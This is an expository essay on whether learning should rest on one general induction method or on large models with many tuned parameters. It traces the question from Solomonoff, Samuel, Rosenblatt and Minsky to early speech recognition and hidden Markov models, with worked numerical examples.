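# One General Learning Algorithm or Large Models with Many Tuned Parameters

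## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by using data. Since the 1950s, its researchers have disagreed about how to build them. Some want a single learning method, derived from a principle such as "prefer the shortest explanation", that works on any problem without redesign. Others build a large model, meaning a formula of fixed shape with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and have a computer tune the numbers until the formula fits the data. Today's chatbots are made by tuning on a huge scale. It is hard to say whether their success settles the argument, partly because researchers have used "algorithm", "simple" and "general" in different senses.

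This dispute is related to a better-known one, over whether to write human knowledge into a program or let the program learn. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that learning and search win in the long run because computers keep getting cheaper. One of his examples is chess, where most researchers had tried to encode what good players understand, but massive, deep search beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton advises building in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Both sides of the present dispute can accept this advice, which leaves open whether the meta-method should come from a theory of induction or from making tunable models bigger.

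### Learning as prediction of the next symbol

Very different learners are easier to compare on a single task, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the standard one. A sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, a predictor, which is a fixed rule applied to everything seen so far, assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. Text, sound and images can all be written as bits, and answering a question can be treated as continuing a sequence that starts with the question. Sterkenburg describes the set-up as so general that other learning problems can be coded into it.

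Language models do the same with words, or pieces of words, in place of bits. The simplest kind in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) uses only the previous word and counts how often each word follows it. In 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant-information system, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". That 0.33 is a *parameter*, a number in the model that training sets from data. Parameters in a neural network are also called weights. The system's vocabulary had 1,446 words, so the model can have about two million parameters, one for each pair of words. The number of previous words the model uses is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that people choose before training.

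A model that reproduced its training text perfectly and failed on all other text would be useless. Jurafsky and Martin therefore split the data into a training set for learning the parameters, a development set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. *Generalisation* means doing well on data that played no part in training. Models usually fail to generalise because of *overfitting*, which means they have learned accidental patterns in the training data that will not recur.

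### A model with two parameters

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one needs two parameters, the probability *a* that 0 follows 1 and the probability *b* that 1 follows 0.

The last symbol is a 1, so the forecast depends on *a*. Four of the five 1s already have a successor, and each time it was a 0. The raw proportion, 4/4, would make the next 0 certain, which is a lot to conclude from four observations. *Add-one smoothing*, an idea that goes back to Laplace, counts each outcome as if it had occurred once more than it did:

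*a* = (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6.

The usual score for such a forecast is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the smoothed model's loss is 0.26 if a 0 comes next and 2.58 if a 1 does. The raw proportion's loss is zero if a 0 comes next and infinite if a 1 does.

Log loss in base 2 is also a length in bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) restates the classical result that two people who share a predictor can send each other a sequence in a number of bits equal to its total log loss, to within one bit for the whole message. Predicting a sequence well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well. In the ten-symbol example above, the two-parameter model starts with no counts, gives the first symbol a probability of 1/2, and updates its counts after each symbol. The probabilities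 it assigns to the symbols that occur are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 3/4, 3/4, 4/5, 4/5 and 5/6. Their product is 1/60, so the sequence takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, compared with 10 bits for a predictor that always assigns 1/2.

Counting works for a table, but a neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and no simple count gives the right value for a parameter in the middle layers. Researchers use *gradient descent* instead. The computer works out how the loss on the training data would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For *a* alone, with natural logarithms, the loss on the four observed successors is −4 ln *a*, which has a slope of −8 at a starting guess of 0.5. With a learning rate (the hyperparameter that sets the size of the step) of 0.01, *a* rises to 0.58, then to about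 0.65. With more steps it approaches 1, the same overconfident answer as the raw proportion, because that value fits the training data best. Stopping early or using more data would reduce this overfitting.

Large language models differ from small ones more in quantity than in kind. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents a small Python script that uses a list of people's names to train a network of the same family as the large models. With a vocabulary of 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name, the network has one layer, a width of 16 and 4,192 parameters. At each of 1,000 steps, the script takes one name, computes the log loss of the network's forecast for each letter, and then adjusts all the parameters with a refined form of gradient descent.

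### Priors and inductive bias

Add-one smoothing follows exactly from *Bayes' rule*, which is a rule for using data to revise the weights on competing hypotheses. Each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The weights before any data are the *prior*. Here the hypotheses are all the possible values of *a* between 0 and 1, and a uniform prior gives them equal weight. A given value of *a* assigns probability *a*⁴ to four 0s in a row after a 1. The revised weights are therefore proportional to *a*⁴, and the average of *a* under them is 5/6. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, give the general formula, (*n*₀ + β)/(*n* + 2β), where *n* is the number of times the current context has appeared, *n*₀ is the number of times 0 followed it, and β describes the prior, with β = 1 for the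 uniform prior.

The same ten symbols give a different forecast under a different prior. Suppose a reasoner puts half the initial weight on the two-parameter model and half on a rule of strict alternation, in which the first symbol is a coin toss and every later symbol is certain. Strict alternation gave the ten symbols a probability of 1/2, against 1/60 from the two-parameter model, so it now has thirty times the weight. The combined probability that the next symbol is 0 is 185/186. This predictor is a *Bayesian mixture*, which averages the forecasts of several hypotheses, weighted by their priors and by how well they have fit the data so far.

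The data don't determine whether 5/6 or 185/186 is the better number. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one explanation to another that fits the data equally well. A prior is an explicit inductive bias. Other examples are the choice to remember only the last symbol and, in a network, the arrangement of the layers and the way training moves through the possible settings.

### Principled, general and small

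Arguments for "one elegant algorithm" tend to group together three properties, though an algorithm can easily have one without the others: derivation from a principle, good performance on many kinds of problem, and few parameters.

The two-parameter model is very small and principled, since its forecasts follow from Bayes' rule and a uniform prior. But it is nearly useless outside the narrow set of sequences it suits. If the sequence repeats 001 forever, the model keeps giving roughly even odds after each 0, because half the 0s are followed by a 0 and half by a 1. One more symbol of memory would fix this, but would require four parameters instead of two.

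A model can become enormous in this way without becoming less principled. A predictor that remembers the last 20 binary symbols has 2²⁰ contexts, and so over a million parameters. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) derives the best possible forecast for chains with any length of memory when the contexts are independent, and that forecast is still smoothed counting. A Bayesian mixture can even hold infinitely many hypotheses, each with its own weight.

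Having few parameters does not guarantee a sensible inductive bias either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. An unknown function is observed to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The family *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ has two parameters and contains a perfect fit, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which predicts that 0 maps to 0. The family *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ also has two parameters and contains a perfect fit, but that one predicts that 0 maps to 9. Each family has 361 members, so their size gives no reason to prefer either. Most people find the cubic family contrived, and it is, since its inventors chose the leading terms after seeing the data. But that judgement comes from the reader's own inductive bias, not from the number of parameters.

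The useful sense of "general" is predicting *new* data well across many kinds of problem. Being able to approximate almost any function is not enough. A big enough neural network can do that, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can too. Even Karpathy's script has some generality in the useful sense, though no one derived its network's design from a theory of induction. People commenting under the script describe versions that produce melodies or emoji stories instead of names, and the emoji version still has about 4,000 parameters.

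### What counts as the algorithm

Karpathy wrote at the top of the script, "This file is the complete algorithm." *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) notes that the file is about 200 lines long. In Karpathy's view, everything it leaves out only improves efficiency. If so, the builders of large models have had one simple, widely applicable procedure all along, gradient descent on log loss, and the billions of parameters are its output. Someone who uses "algorithm" to mean the finished predictor will object that the predictor is gigantic and that nobody can write it on a page.

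Code length can make this disagreement exact. Blier and Ollivier imagine that Alice wants to send the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to Bob, who already has the images. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. If Alice trains a network with a million parameters and sends it at 32 bits per parameter, the parameters alone take 32 million bits, which seems to count heavily against large models.

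*Prequential coding*, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Dawid and Rissanen in the 1970s and 1980s, takes fewer bits. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends a first batch of labels without using the network. Both then train on that batch, end up with identical parameters, and use the network's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent. With the best network that Blier and Ollivier tried, the total came to 4,100 bits, and the network classified 99.5% of new test images correctly. The same method encoded ten symbols in 5.9 bits with the two-parameter model above.

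Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that "no parameters are ever transmitted," because the receiver can rerun the training. The sender and receiver must agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting values, the training procedure and its hyperparameters. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat the description length of these as a small constant. A model with very many parameters can therefore have a short description, so parameter count alone is the wrong measure of its complexity.

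This doesn't fully settle the argument in favor of Karpathy's side. Yang and colleagues observe that Bob ends up with the parameters, so the information in them must have reached him inside the bits that encoded the labels. The network gets its knowledge from the data, using the learning procedure described in the 200 lines. Recovering the parameters from this short description also takes a lot of computation, because Bob has to repeat all of the training. The 200 lines also specify an architecture, the transformer, which current language models use. Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of its design is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

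### Four positions

Supporters of a *single general method* hold that a correct theory of prediction already exists and that practical systems should try to approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues defend the leading candidate, Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight.

Supporters of *large trained models* believe that progress comes from flexible models, more data and more computation. They cite scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to quantities such as data and computation.

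The *no universal learner* view is that no single algorithm can learn well in every situation. Sterkenburg argues that every learning method a computer can run has restrictive assumptions, which suit some situations and fail in others. The no free lunch theorems are the best-known results of this type.

The remaining view is that *large models learn a general method*. It holds that tuning enough parameters on varied enough data produces something close to the universal predictor that theorists defined. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states this outright. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that language models' ability to pick up new tasks from examples in their input could be read as a sign that they roughly approximate this predictor.

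The two-parameter example illustrates this last idea. Bondaschi and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on log loss, using many random sequences, each with its own hidden values of *a* and *b*. They did not build the smoothing formula into the networks. They then froze the parameters and supplied a new sequence. A one-layer Mamba network gave almost exactly the same forecasts as the smoothed count throughout the sequence. A two-layer transformer came close, and a one-layer transformer failed. For this small family of sequences, tuning many parameters produced the method that Bayes' rule prescribes, but only in networks whose architecture could carry it out.

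## Inductive inference and weight tuning in the first AI programs

Both approaches developed in the United States in the 1950s, among people who knew one another. In the summer of 1956, a small group of mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for about eight weeks to work on what one of them, John McCarthy, had named "artificial intelligence". On 6 August, Arthur Samuel of IBM spoke there about his checkers program, which improved by adjusting the numbers in a formula. In a memo dated 14 August, another participant, Ray Solomonoff, described a machine meant to learn new kinds of problem from worked examples. The record of Samuel's talk comes from Solomonoff's notes, which his widow, Grace Solomonoff, excerpts in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*.

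### Solomonoff's search for a general method

Solomonoff (1926–2009) later recalled a question from his youth: "Was there a general method by which scientists could discover all scientific truths?" *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2013) dates this ambition to about 1942, when he was 16. In a 1950 letter, which is firmer evidence, he wrote that he had worked out how to build a machine that would "think", but had then found that it would not work as well as he expected.

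Solomonoff also started out in networks, publishing three papers on neural nets in the early 1950s, two of them with his teacher Anatole Rapoport. The papers dealt with how far connections reach in a randomly wired net, and the nets did not learn. His other teacher at the University of Chicago, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, mattered more to his later work. Carnap wanted to derive probabilities from the logical structure of a language. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes Solomonoff's aim as a completely general theory of induction without the shortcomings of Carnap's.

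Claude Shannon's theory of information, which connects code lengths with probabilities, gave Solomonoff a more precise puzzle. A method for packing data into the fewest bits would also yield probabilities, but the number of bits depends on the code. Anyone can pack a library into one bit by declaring that "1" stands for that library. Solomonoff had no principled way to forbid this until Marvin Minsky, whom he met in 1952, and McCarthy introduced him to Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer.

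### The machine in the 1956 memo

Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956) describes a design on paper, and he worked through its behaviour on twenty problems by hand. Each example is a grid of symbols, seven squares by ten. The first example and the first problem look like this, with the empty squares left out:

```
= 1 0 1        = 0 ?
  1 0 1          0 1
```

The lower row copies whatever follows the equals sign, but the machine has to find that out. Its rules are small arrangements of symbols with one square marked as the prediction, such as "above a 1 there is another 1". To fill a blank, it follows these steps:

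1. It looks for a stored rule that fits the blank and has no counterexample in any grid so far.
2. If it finds none, it builds new rules by placing symbols, or pieces of earlier rules, into templates that fix their relative positions.
3. It checks the new rules against every stored grid and discards any that fail even once.
4. It raises the "utility" score of the pieces and templates behind successful rules, so that it tries them sooner next time.

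On the problem above, one-symbol rules such as "every square holds a 0" fail immediately. Three two-symbol rules survive, and all predict a 1. Only "above a 1 there is another 1" reflects the copying pattern. The others, including "to the right of a 0 there is a 1", fit the first example only by coincidence, and the next grid eliminates them.

Solomonoff then introduces a new sign, ~, under which the lower row reverses every digit. This breaks all the two-symbol rules, so the machine tries three-symbol rules that include the sign. When a later blank lies one square further from the sign, the machine shifts a template that has already worked and soon finds the rule it needs. In problem 15, Solomonoff wants the machine to connect the sign with reversal anywhere in the row. Because the machine favours simple rules, it instead finds a shorter one that gives the right answer by looking at the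 neighbouring column and ignoring the sign.

The utility scores bring the design surprisingly close to weight tuning. For a rule that has never applied, the machine estimates a utility *p* from a weighted sum of the scores of the rule's template and pieces. Once the rule has applied *C* times in τ blanks, its utility becomes

(*C* + *Wp*) / (τ + *W*),

where *W* is the weight given to the first estimate. Add-one smoothing has the same form, with *p* = 1/2 and *W* = 2. The machine fits the scores and their coefficients by minimising squared error, so they are parameters in the ordinary sense. Here they decide which symbolic rule to try next, while in Samuel's program the parameters were themselves the thing learned.

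Solomonoff acknowledged that the search was exhaustive, that a single error in the data could destroy much of the machine's ability, and that he didn't know whether it could learn binary addition without a row showing the carries. In notes added later he recorded serious difficulties, which in 1980 he thought had to do with the utility calculation. In the original memo, using statistical probability to predict what comes next is mostly a plan for a later version, though the biography credits the memo with doing it. His hopes were much larger than his results, and he expected that a machine that had worked its way up to proving theorems would probably need no new devices to learn chess.

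### From grammars to programs

At Dartmouth, McCarthy proposed that every mathematical problem has the form "given a machine and a desired output, find the input that produces it". Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence doesn't fit this form. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the start of the sequence and then kept going, its continuation would look like a reasonable forecast to someone watching. According to Gács and Vitányi, the discussion made no further progress.

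Solomonoff also drew on Noam Chomsky's work on grammars in the 1957 version of his paper. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates all the sentences of a language. Induction then becomes a search for a simple grammar that generates the good examples and excludes the bad ones. In a 1960 report for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he replaced grammars with programs for a general-purpose computer. A sequence whose shortest program has *n* bits gets a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, before various refinements. This also dealt with the one-bit library, because the computer that decodes the bits is fixed in advance.

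Gács and Vitányi date the report to November 1960. There must have been an earlier version, because Minsky's survey of the field, which the journal received on 24 October, cites one from February.

### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel distinguished two ways to make machines learn. The first was to reward and punish a randomly connected network, which should lead to general-purpose learners. Generality was therefore seen in 1959 as an advantage of networks as well as of theories of induction, but the networks that people could then build were far too small. Samuel chose the second way, designing a system to learn one specific thing, which was feasible but required reprogramming for each new task.

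His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum,

score = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*₁₆*f*₁₆,

plus a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. Each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as mobility, as a difference between the two sides. The coefficients *c* are the parameters. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time.

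The program had no outside ratings of positions to learn from, so it computed its own target. It compared the score it had given a position directly with the score it got by playing on and looking several moves further. If the later score was higher, the formula had undervalued the position, and the features that had counted in its favour needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of this difference, which Samuel called delta. The feature with the highest correlation received the largest coefficient, and the others received smaller ones, scaled by powers of two. The program moved features that repeatedly ranked last back to the reserve list.

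Samuel pointed out that this could go wrong, because a formula that counted the squares on the board would always give consistent scores but be useless for playing. The fixed term for pieces prevented this problem by tying the score to something that matters in the game.

The program practiced by playing a version of itself called Alpha, which kept adjusting its formula, against a version called Beta, which kept its formula fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to move it away from a poor solution that small changes could not improve.

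In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play rose from very poor to what observers called "a better-than-average player". But its learning was erratic. At least 20 features held the largest coefficient at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. After Samuel slowed the changes and corrected other faults, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating in some of the later games. More broadly, he found that a program could learn to beat its author at checkers in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

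The features still came from Samuel, who had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported a new method based on "signature tables", which he thought much superior to the weighted sum. The improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took the approach that Samuel had put off. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he asked how a brain stores what it senses and how that memory affects recognition and behaviour. He later insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and only secondarily a device for recognising patterns (Rosenblatt, 1962).

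In the standard version, light sensors connect at random to a layer of association units. Each unit adds some of its inputs, subtracts others and fires if the total passes a threshold. A response unit then adds up the weights of the association units that fired, and outputs one response if the sum is positive and the other if it is not. Training changes only these weights.

Suppose a picture of an X makes three association units fire, with weights 2, −4 and 1. The sum is −1, so the machine answers "E". Under the error-correction rule, the trainer adds 1 to each weight, making them 3, −3 and 2. The sum is now 2, and the machine answers "X". After a correct answer, the trainer leaves the weights unchanged. Rosenblatt and others proved in the early 1960s that if some setting of these weights classifies all the training pictures correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number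 of corrections. Whether one exists depends on the association units, which were wired at random.

Rosenblatt's group built the machine in hardware as the Mark I. It had 400 photocells and 512 association units, according to *Perceptron*, an online summary of the 1958 paper. The web history *Mark I Perceptron* reports that it learned to tell X from E without error after 20 images, even when the letters were rotated by up to 30 degrees. When they could be rotated to any angle, it was 90% accurate after 60 images. It was a little over 80% accurate at telling E from F, which differ by one stroke.

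### Minsky's verdict in 1961

Minsky had worked on learning networks and wrote his doctoral thesis on them in 1954. In 2010, in a remark quoted by Grace Solomonoff, he said that Ray Solomonoff's symbolic scheme "completely replaced my older approach". He said this half a century after the event, but it is supported by his paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he called Solomonoff's line of work the most promising approach to induction.

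Minsky's survey treats tuning fairly, under the name *hill-climbing*. This is the same idea as gradient descent, except that it raises a score instead of lowering a loss. Minsky wrote that its great virtue is that the effort of finding which direction to move grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. A method that works with many parameters should therefore also work with more of the same kind.

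Minsky thought that hard problems usually have a worse defect than the one many people saw as the main danger, getting stuck on a minor peak. He called this defect the "mesa phenomenon". Most small changes have no effect and a few have a huge one, so a hill-climbing search wanders over flat ground with nothing to guide it. This was a good description of a search guided only by wins and losses, or of a network of units that either fire or don't. It applies much less to networks trained on log loss, where a slight change in a weight usually changes the loss slightly.

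Minsky also worked out when a perceptron's weighted sum is the right thing to compute. Suppose a picture belongs to one of two classes, and its properties are independent within each class. Bayes' rule then multiplies one factor for each property, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A property found in 80% of one class and 20% of the other contributes log 4 when it is present. In this special case, tuned weights give the same answer as Bayes' rule. If the properties depend on one another, the general solution needs a separate cell for each combination, or 2ⁿ cells for *n* properties. Minsky concluded that randomly wired nets could "probably never" recognise a class such as figures with two separated parts.

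Minsky's other objection was *credit assignment*. A game of chess may involve a million internal decisions but produce only one result. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions hardly affect one another. Minsky's example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs for tiny tasks, such as combining two bits. Friedberg's program rewarded the individual instructions in successful programs, and took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance. Samuel's delta mostly avoided this problem because it gave the program something to learn from at each move.

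Minsky accepted that no inductive system can work well in all possible universes. He regarded the problem as technical once a universe, or a collection of them, and a measure of success were given. He saw "some obvious defects" in Solomonoff's 1960 theory and said that someone had to show that its predictions did not depend much on the choice of computer. He was not yet sure what form this result would take. Gács and Vitányi consider dependence on the computer the objection that Solomonoff's report handled most successfully, so Minsky may have seen only the February version.

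Minsky preferred many specialised mechanisms arranged in hierarchies, and doubted that any single simple mechanism would be enough. He predicted that brain-like nets with little initial structure "will never threaten to compete with their more deliberately designed contemporaries" in solving problems. This prediction failed, as tuned networks now dominate AI, though their inner layers are trained, while those in Rosenblatt's standard machine were random.

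### What *Perceptrons* proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert replaced the earlier judgment of "probably never" with mathematical proofs. They studied perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only part of the picture, and asked what such machines could compute with the best possible weights.

A simple case shows how the proofs work. Each association unit takes input from only a small window. The figure has three long parallel bars, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece only if the two strokes join different outer bars to the middle one. Otherwise, one outer bar is left loose.

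No window covers both ends, so apart from a constant the perceptron's total is an amount set by the left end plus an amount set by the right end. Write *L*ₜ and *L*ᵦ for the left amounts when the stroke goes to the top or the bottom, and *R*ₜ and *R*ᵦ for the right. To answer "connected" exactly when the total exceeds a threshold θ, the machine needs

*L*ₜ + *R*ᵦ > θ and *L*ᵦ + *R*ₜ > θ,

*L*ₜ + *R*ₜ ≤ θ and *L*ᵦ + *R*ᵦ ≤ θ.

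Adding the two inequalities in each line gives the same sum of four amounts, which would have to be both more than 2θ and at most 2θ. No weights can satisfy this, so training cannot help.

Minsky and Papert proved related limits for units that draw their points from anywhere in the picture. Telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even requires at least one unit that takes in every point. Recognising connected figures requires the number of points per unit to grow with the picture.

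A perceptron can compute "one or the other but not both" for two inputs if one association unit receives both, although popular accounts often reduce the book to the claim that it cannot. A layered network can solve the odd-or-even problem with one inner unit for each point, where unit *j* receives the whole picture and fires if at least *j* points are dark. Adding the first unit's output, subtracting the second's, and so on, alternating, gives 1 for odd and 0 for even. The open question was whether a machine could learn such inner units from data. Minsky and Papert did not prove that layered networks in general are weak. They offered only an intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and left it to further research to confirm or reject this.

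### The position around 1969

Solomonoff had published his theory in full in 1964, but it drew little notice until the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had reached similar ideas independently, began to cite it in 1968. Its ideal predictor is incomputable, meaning no program can calculate its forecasts exactly, and nobody had an approximation that could compete with Samuel's player on a real task. Solomonoff's employer failed in 1968 after losing its defence funding, and in 1970 he set up a one-man research company.

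The researchers who tuned weights had working machines, and critics could identify precisely where those machines fell short. Samuel had to write his program's features by hand, and Rosenblatt's standard perceptron got its features from random wiring. Neither had a reliable way for a machine to learn its own features.

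## Speech recognition as the first large test

In 1969, the year *Perceptrons* appeared, John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked another young field in a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He believed that people follow speech largely by guessing what the speaker is likely to say, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* quotes the letter at length, including Pierce's complaint that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment" because researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways.

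Pierce had influence with funders, and a committee he chaired had already persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, the letter led Bell Labs to give up speech recognition for several years. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the translation report, but two ambitious American projects began soon afterwards, at the Defense Department's research agency ARPA in 1971 and at IBM in 1972.

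### The ARPA project

ARPA (later DARPA) set its contractors the goal of building a system by 1976 that would accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. A study group under Allen Newell had recommended using many more kinds of knowledge. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) lists the group's six levels of knowledge, from acoustics through vocabulary and sentence structure to meaning.

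Extra knowledge seemed necessary because sound alone is often ambiguous. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has four candidates for a three-word phrase. Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie-Mellon University, followed Newell's advice closely. Independent programs each covered one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or phrases, and wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard" with a credibility rating. A new guess could trigger another program to check or extend it, and a scheduler gave computing time to the most promising ones.

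James and Janet Baker, graduate students at the same university, went the other way with Dragon. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, proposed to represent every kind of knowledge by "a single, general, abstract model". This was a network of states, in which each path spelled out one pronunciation of one permitted sentence. Probabilities governed the moves between states and the sounds that went with them. For every state *j* and every hundredth of a second *t*, Dragon computed

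best(*t*, *j*) = the largest value, over all states *i*, of best(*t* − 1, *i*) × P(move from *i* to *j*) × P(sound at *t*, given that move).

This is the probability of the best path that reaches *j* at time *t*. By recording which *i* gave the best path each time, the program could trace the best complete path back from the end. The whole recognition process consisted of two equations, and the search never discarded the right answer early. But it was slow. Baker's formula gives a running time of 48 times the length of the utterance for his smallest network and 179 times for his largest.

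Bruce Lowerre then compared Dragon with Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II, to find out which design choices mattered, and the comparison led to Harpy. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes how Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities. A compiler took 13 hours to combine the grammar, the pronunciations and rules for how words run together into a network of 15,000 nodes. Harpy searched this network with *beam search*, which at each step keeps every path that scores close to the best one and drops the rest. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

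The results below come from Baker, from Erman and colleagues, and from Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, who led the Carnegie-Mellon group.

| System | Design | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | Cooperating modules | Several small tasks | 69% of sentences, 45% of words |
| Dragon (1974) | One probabilistic network, complete search | 102 utterances, vocabularies of 24 to 194 words | 51% of sentences, 17% of words |
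| Harpy (1976) | One network without transition probabilities, beam search | 184 sentences, five speakers, 1,011 words | 5% of sentences misinterpreted, 3% of words wrong |
| Hearsay-II (1976) | Cooperating modules with a blackboard | 22 sentences, one speaker, 1,011 words | 9% of sentences misinterpreted, or 26% with a harder grammar |

Two other contractors' systems misinterpreted 56% and 76% of sentences, though their grammars allowed many more words at each point. Erman and colleagues conclude that only Harpy clearly met the specifications. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, also singles out Harpy, which got 91% of sentences correct.

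Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's project, remembered the outcome differently. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 talk, he calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest. If "best" means most accurate, the figures don't support him. Dragon got half its sentences wrong with vocabularies of under 200 words, and it was not in the final comparison of 1976. But he was right about which idea would last. Dragon made well under half as many word errors as Hearsay-I on what seem to be the same recordings (both sets contain 578 words), and its design was much simpler. Harpy's network also descended from Dragon's, so the two systems were less opposed than Jelinek's account implies.

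The project did not yet show that fitted parameters were the better approach, because Harpy learned its sound templates from recordings but people wrote its grammar and its rules for word boundaries. Erman and colleagues attribute its lead over Hearsay-II partly to fast search, which let it keep doubtful paths for longer, and partly to better boundary rules and more debugging. They expected Harpy's simple network to have trouble with tasks that needed more complex knowledge. IBM took on such a task with models that were, if anything, simpler.

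### IBM's formula

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words, *W*. The voice, the room and the microphone turn it into an acoustic signal, *A*, and the machine has to recover *W*. Bayes' rule gives

P(*W* | *A*) = P(*A* | *W*) P(*W*) / P(*A*).

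Since P(*A*) is the same for every candidate, the machine can ignore it and choose the *W* that maximises P(*A* | *W*) P(*W*). IBM called the model of P(*A* | *W*) the *acoustic model* and the model of P(*W*) the *language model*, a term that now covers the systems behind chatbots.

Suppose a recording fits "till Bob" twice as well as "tell Bob", but "tell Bob" is 50 times as common in text. The product of the two probabilities is then 25 times as large for "tell Bob". Pierce had insisted that listeners guess from what they know, and P(*W*) expresses that guess as a number that a computer can estimate from text.

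Both probabilities in the formula have to be estimated, and this was most of the work. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983) gave special attention to estimating parameters from sparse data.

### Hidden Markov models and how they learn

IBM's equipment labelled each hundredth of a second of sound with one of 200 symbols. A *hidden Markov model* was then used to calculate P(*A* | *W*), the probability of the symbols *A* given the words *W*. In such a model, each state in an unseen sequence emits an observable signal.

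A toy model of one speech sound has two states and two possible symbols, x and y. State 1 emits x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. After each symbol, the process stays in its state or moves on, with probability 1/2 each. Moving on from state 2 ends the sound. Suppose the recording is x, x, y. The process started in state 1 and finished in state 2, but the recording doesn't show when it changed over. There are two possibilities:

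- a change after the second symbol, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.064;
- a change after the first symbol, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.016.

The model's probability for the recording is their sum, 0.08.

Training has to find good values for these parameters even though nobody has marked where the state changes. The standard method, the *forward-backward algorithm*, uses the current parameters to divide each observation between the states according to how likely each state is to have produced it. The later change accounts for 80% of the total probability, so the middle x counts as 0.8 of an observation for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2. State 2 now has 0.2 of an x and one y, so its new probability of emitting y is 1/1.2, or 0.83. Re-estimating all the parameters in this way raises the probability of the recording from 0.08 to about 0.18. The algorithm then repeats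 these steps with the new values, and no round can lower the probability of the recording.

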